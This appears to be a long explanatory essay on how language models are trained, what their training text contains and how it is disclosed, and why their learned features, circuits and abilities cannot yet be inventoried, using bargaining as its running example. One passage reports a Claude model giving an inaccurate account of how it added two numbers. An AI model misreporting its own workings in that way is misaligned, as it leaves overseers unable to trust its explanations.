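# What Language Models Learn from the Written Record, and Why Their Contents Cannot Yet Be Listed

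## How a language model is made from text, and what a list of its contents would be

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates the probability of every word or piece of a word that might come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Developers train them on a large part of what people have written and digitised, and the models learn many things that nobody deliberately taught them, such as grammar, the capital of Texas, how apologies usually go and how to haggle. Some of what they learn bears on strategy, deception and persuasion. Users, regulators and developers therefore have an obvious reason to want a complete list of what a given model contains, but nobody has one for any large model.

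Bargaining is a useful example because people have written about it in novels, contracts, economics textbooks and advice columns, and models already do it. For *Project Deal*, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, ran a classified-ads marketplace for a week among employees in its San Francisco office, with Claude agents bargaining on their behalf. One of its questions was whether stronger models would have an advantage. If someone asked for a list of everything one of those agents knew about bargaining, what would be on it, and how could anyone tell that it was complete?

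### One sentence through a model

Before a language model trains on the sentence "The buyer rejected the first offer", software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each word is one token, the sentence has six. The model must predict each token after the first from the ones before it. It predicts "buyer" from "The", "rejected" from "The buyer", and so on up to "offer". The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka explains that the input and the correct answers are the same text, offset by one token. People therefore don't have to label the text. The model can make all five graded predictions in a single pass because a mask stops each position from using the tokens after it.

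Most major models use much the same design, the decoder-only transformer, to get from "The buyer rejected the first" to a probability for "offer". *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) calls this consistency remarkable. The model begins by looking up a list of numbers for each token. This list starts the token's residual stream, a running total that every layer takes its input from and adds its output to. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues describe the residual stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all the layers communicate through it. It may hold hundreds of numbers per token in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

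Attention layers alternate with MLP ("multilayer perceptron") layers. An attention layer moves information between tokens, so that the position holding "first" can receive information from "buyer" and "rejected". An MLP layer then processes each position separately. It consists of neurons, units that each compute one number per token, and typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has numbers. Any number the model computes along the way, in a neuron or in the residual stream, is called an activation. After the last layer, the model turns the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and then turns the scores into probabilities.

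Elhage and colleagues studied what the layers contribute by taking them away. A transformer with no layers can use only the current token, so the best it can do is reproduce how often one token follows another ("Obama" after "Barack"). After "first" it would predict "time", or whatever most often follows "first", even if "buyer" appeared earlier in the sentence. With a single attention layer, earlier tokens can also affect the prediction, so "buyer", several words back, can raise the probability of "offer".

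Training is what makes it do so. Suppose that early on the model gives "offer" a probability of 0.02. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of that probability, about 3.9. At a probability of 0.5 it would be about 0.7. Over a whole text the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

where $x_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $\theta$ stands for all the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model computes. A procedure called backpropagation works out how much each parameter contributed to the loss, and an optimiser changes each one slightly, in the direction that would have made "offer" more probable. Then comes the next batch of text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts model sizes at anything from millions of parameters to over a trillion. The training text often runs to trillions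 of tokens. According to *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), recent commercial systems use hundreds or thousands of tokens per parameter, where about 20 would make the best use of a fixed training budget; the extra training buys a model that is cheaper to run.

A model uses the same parameters for every prediction, so adjusting them to better predict a sentence about a buyer also changes, very slightly, what the model predicts about tenants, hostage-takers and used cars. This sharing is how a model can produce a sensible counter-offer that appears nowhere in its training text. It also suggests that the part of the model that handles bargaining may be hard to find and copy out.

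### From base model to assistant

Developers call this first and longest stage pretraining, and they call the resulting model a base model. A base model continues the text it is given. Given an advertisement for a bicycle and a buyer's opening message, it may write the seller's reply, then the buyer's answer, then the next advertisement on the page. Pretraining does not reward the model for getting a good price or for being honest. Raschka points out that the loss does not mark statements as true or false, so a sound negotiation manual and a swindler's pitch in a novel count the same.

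Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or agent that takes one side of a conversation and follows its instructions. Developers do this with examples of good answers, human preferences between answers, and rewards for success. The division between pretraining and post-training is less tidy in practice. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes pretraining, then "midtraining", then an extension to longer texts, and finally the fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning that produce the finished Think and Instruct models. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* describes midtraining as a stage between the two main ones that can widen the subjects a model handles, for example through carefully chosen data.

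*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) cites evidence that models learn many of their final capabilities in pretraining, and that common kinds of post-training mainly raise the chance of a useful answer on the first try. That evidence concerns reasoning and may not apply to an agent's skill at bargaining, which a developer could train by rewarding good deals directly. Even if it does apply, a list made from the base model would cover most of what the agent *can* do but could still be badly wrong about what it usually does.

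### What developers choose

A haggling program written by hand would contain a line such as "refuse any offer below 80% of the asking price", which anyone could find and read, but a language model has no such line. Chris Olah of Anthropic likes to say that such systems are "grown more than they are built". His colleague Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, explains in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay of April 2025, that developers choose the basic architecture, the broad type of data and the high-level training algorithm, and that the model's mechanisms emerge from these.

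The training loss depends only on the probabilities the model outputs, not on how the model computes them, so training keeps whatever internal arrangement lowers the loss. This can produce odd methods that no engineer designed. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that a Claude model adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths, one estimating the answer and another computing its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

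So a model's account of its own bargaining would be poor evidence of how it bargains.

### Information, representation and behaviour

An agent that haggles well presumably keeps track of things like the lowest price the seller would take. But "keeps track" is vague, and so is "representation", which machine-learning researchers often apply to any activation. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposes a stricter definition, under which a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about that property, the model uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

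A researcher can check for information fairly easily by training a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the seller's lowest price from the agent's activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is there, but the model may not use it. A seller's choice of words correlates with her lowest price, so activations that register the words will also carry information about the price, whether or not anything later in the model uses it. *Use and usability* (2026) argues similarly that information in one brain area, even in an easily decoded format, plays no role in behaviour if it never reaches the rest of the system.

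Checking whether an agent uses information requires an intervention, a deliberate change to its activations. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives a version of Harding's test in which the researcher removes the information and checks whether performance falls. If the agent's offers are just as good afterwards, it was not using what the probe found. Anthropic ran a similar test, but replaced the information instead of removing it. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a Claude model activated its concept of Texas as a step towards answering "Austin". When the researchers swapped in California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". Harding also wants representations to explain failures as well as successes. For example, an agent might represent the seller's lowest price as 40 when it is really 60, and lose the deal by making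 an insulting offer.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that her criteria tie every representation to a particular task, so a conclusion about haggling over bicycles would not extend to haggling over rents. It also says the test need not include misrepresentation. Neither objection applies to the core idea that a representation is a pattern of activations that carries information and that the model uses.

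A model's behaviour may not match its contents. *Inside-Out* (2025) tested whether three language models hold more factual knowledge than they express, by comparing how accurately one can rank possible answers from a model's internal workings and from its outputs. The internal rankings were more accurate in all three models, by a relative average of 40%. This shows that the models contain extra information in Harding's sense, but not whether they use it. Conversely, an agent might make a shrewd counter-offer without representing anybody's lowest price, only because its training text contained nearly the same exchange. A transcript of the negotiation would look the same whether or not the agent represented that price.

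### Three grades of inventory

The most basic list would be of features, the single concepts or properties that a model represents. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) mentions parts of speech, named entities and semantic relationships. For bargaining, one would expect "deadline", "bluff" and "the other side's lowest price", and very likely many features that have no name in English. A complete list would require agreement on what counts as one feature, and it is unclear, for example, whether "a low offer from a stranger" is one or two. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says that a satisfying formal definition of a feature remains elusive, and without one nobody can say when the list is complete. The list would also be very long. Using sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting activations into candidate features, Anthropic found over 30 million in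 Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more. If that guess is about right, the 30 million are about 3% of the total.

Even a complete list of features would not be enough to tell an honest agent from a dishonest one. Both agents' lists would include "bluff", since a model can hardly predict text about bluffing without representing it. Telling them apart requires knowing their circuits, which are sets of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. For example, one circuit might take "the buyer must decide by Friday" and "the buyer has already raised her offer twice" and turn them into "hold the price".

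A complete list of circuits would account for everything the model computes, on every sort of input. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* offers a way to measure progress towards one: an explanation is faithful to a model, over some range of inputs, to the extent that the activations it predicts at each layer match the real ones. The range matters because circuits that explain haggling over furniture in English might fail on a wage dispute in Tagalog. In 2025 Anthropic needed a few hours of human effort to understand the circuits behind a prompt of a few dozen words, and its method captured only a fraction of the computation. Amodei expected a model to contain millions of circuits. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) says the field's central open question is still whether techniques that work on narrow behaviours and small systems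 can scale to the largest models. It also calls for a clearer theory of how circuits combine into abilities such as planning, so even a full list of circuits might not show how well the agent bargains.

Most people would want a list of abilities and dispositions, meaning what the model can do and what it tends to do. The difficulty here lies in specifying what to test for. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at something if it "tried". Testing that requires someone to choose the situations and define success. In bargaining, success could mean getting the best price, reaching any deal at all, or reaching a deal after which the other side would come back. An agent could do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

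What a model can do also depends on its surroundings. Harding and Sharadin identify a model with the function that its parameters compute, and treat everything around it (hidden instructions, content filters, the rule for picking a token from the probabilities) as background conditions. With better instructions, the same parameters may bargain much better. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) separates latent abilities, which the right prompt or intervention can bring out, from absent ones, which the model would need more training to acquire. A failed test does not distinguish the two, so a complete list would have to cover every task under every condition that might bring the ability out. For dispositions, it would also have to cover every situation in which the agent might, say, bluff without being told to.

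Some researchers use models to search for abilities. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025), a "scientist" model invents families of tasks, tries them on a "subject" model and reports the surprising results. This tries more tasks than people could by hand, but the report can only include abilities that some task exercised.

### Why the parameters are not the list

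Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the parameters, has a complete, ordered list of those parameters. They can use it to compute the model's probabilities for any text and to record or alter any activation. Research on features and circuits depends on this kind of access. However, the download does not include any of the three inventories.

Most of a model's parameters mean nothing individually, which makes its contents hard to list. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the residual stream, along with all the matrices that interact with it, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Two files of parameters could therefore have almost no numbers in common and still produce the same bargainer, so there is no point in looking for the seller's lowest price at a fixed place in the list. Neurons are a more promising place to look, but most are polysemantic,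 meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network fits in more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. All the parameters are available, but they still have to be explained, a task that Elhage and colleagues liken to turning a compiled program back into source code that a person can read.

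Running the model does not solve this problem, because testers can try only a sample of the possible inputs. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows more than $10^{28}$ different inputs of six tokens, the length of the sentence about the buyer, and a real negotiation may run to thousands of tokens. Elhage and colleagues observed in 2021 that developers and users were routinely discovering capabilities, some of them harmful, years after a model's training had ended.

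## What the training text contains and how much of it is documented

The published figures for language models' training text fall far short of the whole digitised record of human writing, though people sometimes describe the models as trained on all of it. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), the technical report on a mid-sized model, gives 20.7 trillion tokens. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) gives 17 trillion for Apertus 1.5, a family of open models. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 give only "More than 10 trillion tokens", the highest range on a European Union form, so the actual totals could be 11 trillion or 200 trillion.

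### How much text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated how much text developers could train on. Most of them worked at the research organisation Epoch AI. They took the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages, and multiplied it by the plain text on an average page (7,000 bytes) and by a quarter of a token per byte:

$$250 \times 10^{9} \times 7{,}000 \times \tfrac{1}{4} \approx 440 \text{ trillion tokens}$$

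All three inputs are uncertain, so the researchers simulated that uncertainty and got a central estimate of 510 trillion tokens for 2024, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They estimated the whole web, including what search engines cannot reach, at 3,100 trillion tokens by adding up what internet users have uploaded each year. The 20.7 trillion tokens behind JoyAI-LLM Flash equal about 4% of the 510 trillion and less than 1% of the 3,100 trillion.

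The 4% figure overstates the gap, because a lot of web text is not worth training on. Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers could use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without losing much performance, which is 50 to 200 trillion tokens on the central estimate. They put the effective stock at about 400 trillion tokens, after allowing for several passes over the good text, and projected that the largest training runs would use all of it around 2028. OpenAI and Anthropic may be close to using that much or nowhere near it, and readers cannot tell which from a ticked box.

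Much of what people write never enters a training corpus. The same researchers estimate that messaging apps and closed platforms such as Facebook each hold roughly a quadrillion tokens, about twice as much as the indexed web. Crawlers do not reach private messages on apps such as WhatsApp, but developers do get some private writing from their own users. OpenAI may train on conversations in products such as ChatGPT, subject to users' settings, and Anthropic may train on chats whose users allow it. Letters, ledgers and court files that nobody has scanned are also missing, both from corpora and from the estimates above, which are based on web pages and internet users.

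Small languages make up very little of the training text. Apertus's training text covers more than 1,000 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, which is unusually many, but each language's share follows its share of the web. Even a language with many speakers is almost absent if it has few web pages.

Website owners also withhold text. In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) found that a quarter of the thousand most visited sites and a tenth of the top million restricted AI crawlers. Among news outlets, 34.2% disallowed GPTBot, the crawler OpenAI uses to collect training text. The Swiss National AI Institute applied opt-outs retroactively, deleting a site's pages from every crawl since 2013 if the site had opted out by January 2025.

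### From a web crawl to a training mixture

Most web corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of over 250 billion pages. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes how one team processed the archive's snapshots from 2013 to 2024, following methods from earlier open corpora. Software first extracted the main text of each page and dropped headers, footers and advertisements. A classifier then kept only the pages it rated as English with a confidence above 0.5. To remove exact duplicates, a program computed a fingerprint of every document and kept one copy of each, which cut the total by 78%, from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. A blocklist of spam and adult sites removed about another 1% of the original total, leaving 39.1 billion.

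Exact matching misses pages that differ only by a date or a menu. Many developers therefore also use MinHash, which estimates how much two documents overlap by comparing small samples of their word sequences. Some also search for repeated strings inside documents. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) reports that one drop-down menu of month names appeared 156,000 times in Common Crawl.

Quality filtering comes next and can remove most of what is left. For *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a corpus of European Portuguese built from a web archive, simple rules reduced 1.7 billion entries to 731 million. Deduplication within each of the archive's 71 collections left 148 million documents, or 176 billion tokens. A quality classifier and deduplication across collections reduced this to 41 billion tokens. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a corpus of 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots,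 and an "educational" subset less than a tenth the size.

At this stage developers decide what counts as good writing. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* fine-tuned language models to grade every document on factual accuracy, grammar, information density and several other qualities. Index-1.9B instead cleaned most of its text with fixed rules, to avoid introducing a model's biases.

None of these reports measures how filtering affects text about bargaining. A filter that grades documents on length, grammar and information content would probably discard "would u take 40 for the bike, can collect today" and keep a textbook chapter on opening offers. The filtered text would then contain more advice about haggling relative to actual haggling.

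Developers then combine the filtered web text with other sources. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a small model whose entire training run outsiders can audit. The training data contains about 450 billion tokens, roughly 80% of them from the web and most of the rest from code, scientific papers and mathematics. Some pages appear twice because two of the web sources overlap and the developers did not remove the duplicates.

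### Books

FineWeb contains only web pages, and its makers suggest that books might improve on it. The best public evidence about books in a commercial model comes from three authors' 2024 copyright suit against Anthropic. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Anthropic downloaded a pirated collection of 196,640 books called Books3, then at least five million copies of books from the pirate site Library Genesis and at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror. In 2024 it began buying print books instead, often second-hand, and spent many millions of dollars on millions of copies. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and discarded the paper. The judge ruled that training on the books and scanning the purchased ones were fair use, but that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library from pirated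 copies.

The figure of seven million pirated books counts copies, not titles, and Anthropic trained each model on selected subsets, so Claude cannot be assumed to have learned from seven million books. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Class Certification* notes that neither side had systematically tallied the overlap between the pirate libraries. Of 82 popular titles tested, the three libraries held 65, 70 and 78, so most of these titles were in more than one library. Anthropic had given the authors suing it a spreadsheet showing the training mixtures for various models, but took it back in April 2025, and the judge held the gaps in the record against the company.

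Even seven million books would be a small part of a modern corpus. At an assumed 100,000 tokens each, they come to 0.7 trillion tokens, less than 7% of a corpus of more than 10 trillion if the model goes through each copy once. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had come to value books most highly for their well-organised analyses, captivating stories and "good writing". In its 2026 summary for Claude Opus 5, the company covers print books in one sentence, saying that a portion of the data "comes from acquired physical texts".

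### Text written by models

Models generated some of the training text. OpenAI used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, along with more specialised models, to generate text for training GPT-6 Astra, partly to cover subjects and languages where training data are scarce. Anthropic and the Swiss National AI Institute also report using synthetic data, but none of the three organisations says how much it used.

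Model-written text also enters the training data through web crawls, because people post it online. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2024 report that OpenAI alone was generating 100 billion words a day. That is 36.5 trillion words a year, close to their estimate of all the high-quality words in Common Crawl. Most of this output presumably stayed in private chats, so we can't tell from this figure how much of the web is model-written. But OpenAI's crawling for GPT-6 Astra ran until about May 2026, and people had been posting chatbot text for years by then. GPT-6 Astra could therefore have learned about negotiation partly from earlier models' descriptions of it.

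### What auditors have counted

One person reading 250 words a minute without sleep would need about 100,000 years to read the Apertus text, assuming 0.8 words per token, so auditors have to count and search by machine. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built tools for this in *What's In My Big Data?* and ran sixteen analyses on ten English corpora totalling more than 35 terabytes.

Researchers have found a great deal of repetition in training corpora. About half of the documents in RedPajama, an open imitation of the data behind Meta's first LLaMA model, were duplicates. More than 60% of the documents in The Pile were also duplicates, largely because its makers deliberately repeated some sources. A notice telling visitors to register before logging in appeared 1.8 million times in a corpus called OSCAR. The corpora also differed greatly in where their text came from. The scientific-paper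 site arxiv.org accounted for more than 12% of RedPajama, while no single site supplied as much as 0.05% of C4, another widely used corpus.

The largest corpus, mC4-en, held an estimated 200 million email addresses and 4 billion phone numbers, although in a hand check only about two thirds of the apparent phone numbers were real. A classifier marked between 1% and 16.5% of documents as toxic, depending on the corpus, but for some corpora a second method, based on a taxonomy, gave far lower figures. The researchers also searched four of the corpora for 82 sets of test questions that developers use to evaluate models, and did not find 67 of them. But RedPajama contained all of COPA, a test of causal reasoning, so a model trained on RedPajama might score well on COPA only because it had seen the questions before.

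These corpora date from 2023 or earlier, and developers have changed their filters since, so the percentages may not hold for current models.

### Negotiation, propaganda, fraud, strategy and games

None of the sixteen analyses sorts text by subject, so they give no amounts for negotiation, propaganda, fraud, military strategy or games. A later paper, *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), presents 24 trillion tokens of web text with subject labels of up to three digits, modelled on the Dewey Decimal System that libraries use to shelve books. In Dewey, 355 is military science and 794 is indoor games of skill, so anyone with the corpus could count the documents on either subject.

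The other three subjects are harder to count because none has its own three-digit class. Dewey puts fraud under criminology and propaganda under social processes, and it splits negotiation between management and social interaction. Subject labels also describe what a document is about, which often differs from what one could learn from it. A novel in which a swindler wins a widow's trust is classed as literature, and an online argument over the price of a sofa might be classed as furniture. The Apertus developers put extra emphasis on law, including a collection with many contracts, but a contract records what the parties agreed and usually omits how they negotiated it. Even a careful count by subject would therefore miss much of the text that could teach a model to bargain or deceive.

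Outsiders cannot count what is in the training text of the leading commercial models because they do not have the text. OpenAI describes the sites it crawled only by broad type, such as "legal and government resources" and "community and general-interest sites", and gives no amounts.

### What developers disclose

Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere score AI companies each year on 100 indicators of openness. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average score fell to 40 out of 100, from 58 the year before, and training data was among the subjects companies were most secretive about. The fall probably overstates how much companies changed, because the researchers had added indicators, made several existing ones stricter and scored some companies for the first time, according to the index's website (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

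Legislators have started to require disclosure. Under a California law, OpenAI and Anthropic filed general descriptions of their data, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. The EU has enforced this requirement since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

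The required detail is modest, however. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) lets developers report the size of their training data using three very broad ranges. They do not have to disclose the exact mix of sources, which the Commission treats as a possible trade secret. Large companies do have to summarise the websites that make up the top 10% by amount of text collected.

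In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for public summaries of training content and found four, plus a similar document from Microsoft, but nothing from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). All six companies have since published summaries. By early December 2026, *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, listed 80 summaries, along with 46 models that the lab thought should have one but did not.

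The number of public summaries has grown, but they give little more detail. In August, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no provider had listed the specific websites it crawled, and that most of those using Common Crawl did not say which version they used. Where the form asks for the most relevant domain names, Anthropic mentions "Top-level domains such as .com, .org, and .net".

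The AI Accountability Lab gives GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, Claude Opus 5 a C and a D+, and Apertus 1.5 a B+ and an A+. The lab treats optional fields as compulsory, so a low grade doesn't prove that a company broke the law. But the documents clearly differ in substance. The Swiss institute behind Apertus names its datasets and is publishing the code that prepares them, so that others can rebuild the corpus. OpenAI names only one dataset, Common Crawl.

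### Why a full catalogue would not be an inventory

Elazar and colleagues wrote that even if companies shared their training data, it would be unclear where to start understanding it as a whole. They still argue that the way to understand a model's behaviour is through its data. This is supported by the fact that models often do better on things that appear frequently in the training text. If OpenAI published a catalogue of every document, its source and how many times the model trained on it, that would help people guess what the model can do.

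But a catalogue of the training text would not list what a model contains after training, as an inventory must. The Apertus summary gives a single figure of 17 trillion tokens for two models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. If the catalogue were the inventory, both models would have the same contents, even though the larger has almost nine times as many parameters to hold them.

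The smaller model has one parameter for about every 2,000 tokens, so it could not keep all that text word for word. Anthropic tells users that its models "do not store text like a database", though models memorise some passages. The catalogue would not show which passages the model memorised or what it kept of the rest. Researchers have to trace an ability back to particular documents, or retrain the model without them, to find out whether the ability depends on them.

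A complete catalogue of the training text might show that a model had trained on 50,000 accounts of people bluffing, but not whether the model applies what it learned to spotting bluffs, bluffing, or both. It would also omit any tactic the model had pieced together from several documents.

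## Why predicting text should produce internal structure

A model cannot store all its training text, so it must learn something more compact. In theory, this could include the unstated causes of the text, such as who is writing, what they believe and what they want. A model that infers these causes will predict text better than one that does not, so training on prediction alone should push a model towards representing them.

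### Loss as compression

With logarithms to base 2, the unit of loss is the bit, so a token with probability 1/2 costs 1 bit and a token with probability 1/4 costs 2. The average cost over text from some source is the cross-entropy,

$$H(p, q) = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 q(x)$$

where $p(x)$ is the true probability of a text $x$ and $q(x)$ is the probability the model gives it. The cross-entropy is lowest when $q$ matches $p$ exactly. Some cost remains even then, because people do not write predictably.

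These bits correspond to the size of a compressed file. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) traces the link between prediction and compression to Claude Shannon's papers of 1948 and 1951, and *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains how arithmetic coding uses it. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it into one section per possible token, each with a width proportional to the model's probability for that token. It keeps the section for the token that actually comes next, divides that section in the same way, and repeats this until the text ends. The width of the last interval equals the model's probability for the whole text, and a binary number that identifies the interval takes about as many bits as the loss. Anyone with the same model can turn that number back into the text, so a lower loss means a smaller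 file.

Delétang and colleagues tried this on the first billion bytes of English Wikipedia. The common program gzip, which looks for repeated strings, reduced them to 32.3% of their original size. Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, reduced them to 8.3%. That figure excludes the model's parameters, which take up about 140 billion bytes. Chinchilla's training text included Wikipedia, and a model that large could have memorised a lot of it. But memorised text would not explain why Chinchilla, after training mainly on text, also compressed image patches better than PNG and speech recordings better than FLAC, formats made for images and audio.

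### Two speakers

Gzip can compress text considerably without modeling who wrote it. A small example shows what a predictor gains by inferring the writer. Suppose one of two equally likely speakers is answering a series of yes-or-no questions. Speaker A says "yes" 90% of the time, and speaker B says it 10% of the time. A predictor that ignores who is speaking can only give "yes" a probability of 0.5, so it needs 1 bit to encode each answer.

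A better predictor uses the first answer as evidence. If that answer is "yes", the probability that A is speaking rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the probability of another "yes" is

$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$$

The average loss on the second answer is then about 0.68 bits. As the answers accumulate, the predictor can identify the speaker with near certainty, and the average loss on each new answer falls towards 0.47 bits. It does this without being told that there are two speakers, and the loss has no term for them.

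However, the predictor does not need anything that resembles a person. It could keep a running count of "yes" answers minus "no" answers, because the odds that A is speaking depend only on that difference. A simpler method would be to use only the most recent answer. The average loss would then be 0.68 bits for each answer after the first, which achieves about 60% of the possible reduction, but the predictor would never become surer who is speaking.

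The same reasoning applies to any hidden cause $z$ of a text. The best prediction is an average over the possible causes, weighted by how probable each one is given the text so far:

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}) = \sum_z p(z \mid x_{1:t})\, p(x_{t+1} \mid z, x_{1:t})$$

In a letter offering a flat for rent, $z$ might include what the landlord believes about the market, whether she is in a hurry, how good she is at selling, and whether she is writing to a student or a lawyer. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) argues that ideal prediction would simulate both the writer's mind and the reader the writer imagined. The imagined reader matters most in persuasive writing, because a good sales letter appeals to what its recipient already wants.

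Training a model to predict text encourages it to learn a distinction only if the distinction improves its predictions. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) gives an example: a model will learn to tell the Golden Gate from the Brooklyn Bridge if that helps it predict text, and otherwise never will. Likewise, training encourages a model to tell a bluffing landlord from a sincere one only if the two write differently or the text later reveals the bluff.

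### Beliefs as points in a triangle

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, turned this argument into a prediction about what a model's activations should look like. They used hidden Markov processes, which move at random between hidden states and emit a token at each move. An ideal observer knows the rules of the process but sees only the tokens, so it holds a belief $\eta$, a list of probabilities for the hidden states. When it sees token $x$, it updates to

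$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

Each entry of the matrix $T^{(x)}$ is the probability of emitting $x$ while moving from one particular state to another. The denominator, in which $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Their main test used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and emits the letters A, B and C. With the settings in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026), the process stays in the same state 90% of the time and emits the letter matching its current state 85% of the time. The observer starts with a belief of one third for each state. After an A, its belief becomes (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If a B follows, the belief becomes about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). Each belief is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Plotting the beliefs for all possible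 sequences produces a fractal.

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer only to predict the next letter. They then looked for the fractal in the 64 numbers of its residual stream, using linear regression to find the flat slice that best matched the calculated beliefs. They found the fractal, which had sharpened gradually during training. A regression fitted to 20% of the data also worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the points collapsed into the centre of the triangle, so the fractal was not just a product of the regression.

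A second process shows why a model should keep information that the next prediction does not need. It emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The first bit does not help a model predict the second, but it is needed to predict the third. In the trained model, the distances between internal states closely matched the distances between the ideal observer's beliefs (R² of 0.95) and matched the distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² of 0.31). Similarly, a buyer in a negotiation who says she must ask her husband may write the same next sentence whether or not she is stalling, but whether she is stalling may affect what she writes a page later.

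These processes had three to five hidden states. Shai and colleagues point out that natural language has far more hidden states than a residual stream has dimensions, so a language model would have to compress its beliefs. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) shows one way this can happen. The researchers combined five hidden processes into a single stream of tokens. Tracking every combination of their states would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately would take only 10. The trained model used about 11. When the researchers added noise that made separate tracking less accurate, models still began with roughly 10 dimensions and used more only later in training. If large language models do the same, they might track a seller's honesty, skill and impatience separately, which would make a list of their contents much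 shorter. But the causes of real text may not be so easy to separate.

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, used text closer to ordinary writing. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight directions, occasionally switching direction according to a fixed rule. Jerpelea then trained a second model, with 110 million parameters, only on the resulting text. A linear readout of the second model's activations identified the current direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 76.2% for an ideal observer with full knowledge of the first model and the rule. A comparison model, trained on text in which the directions switched without the rule, reached 52% on the same documents. Most of the success therefore came from recognising the eight directions, and a smaller part from learning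 how one followed another.

### Modelling the people who write

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) treats a writer's mental states as hidden causes of text. In this account, a writer has beliefs and desires, forms an intention to communicate something, and puts it into words. The training text contains only the words, but a model that predicts them well should infer some of the writer's beliefs, desires, and intentions and use them to predict the next words.

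Andreas illustrated this with an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and a third believed both sets even where they conflicted. Each article had one author, who was not named in the text. Andreas trained a small recurrent network (an older design than the transformer) on 10,000 of these articles. By the fifth token of an article, a linear classifier could identify the type of author from the network's activations with 98% accuracy. When he started the network from the average internal state for the first type of author, 89% of its output matched that type. The network's output could therefore stay consistent with one author's beliefs within an article, even though it was not consistent across articles.

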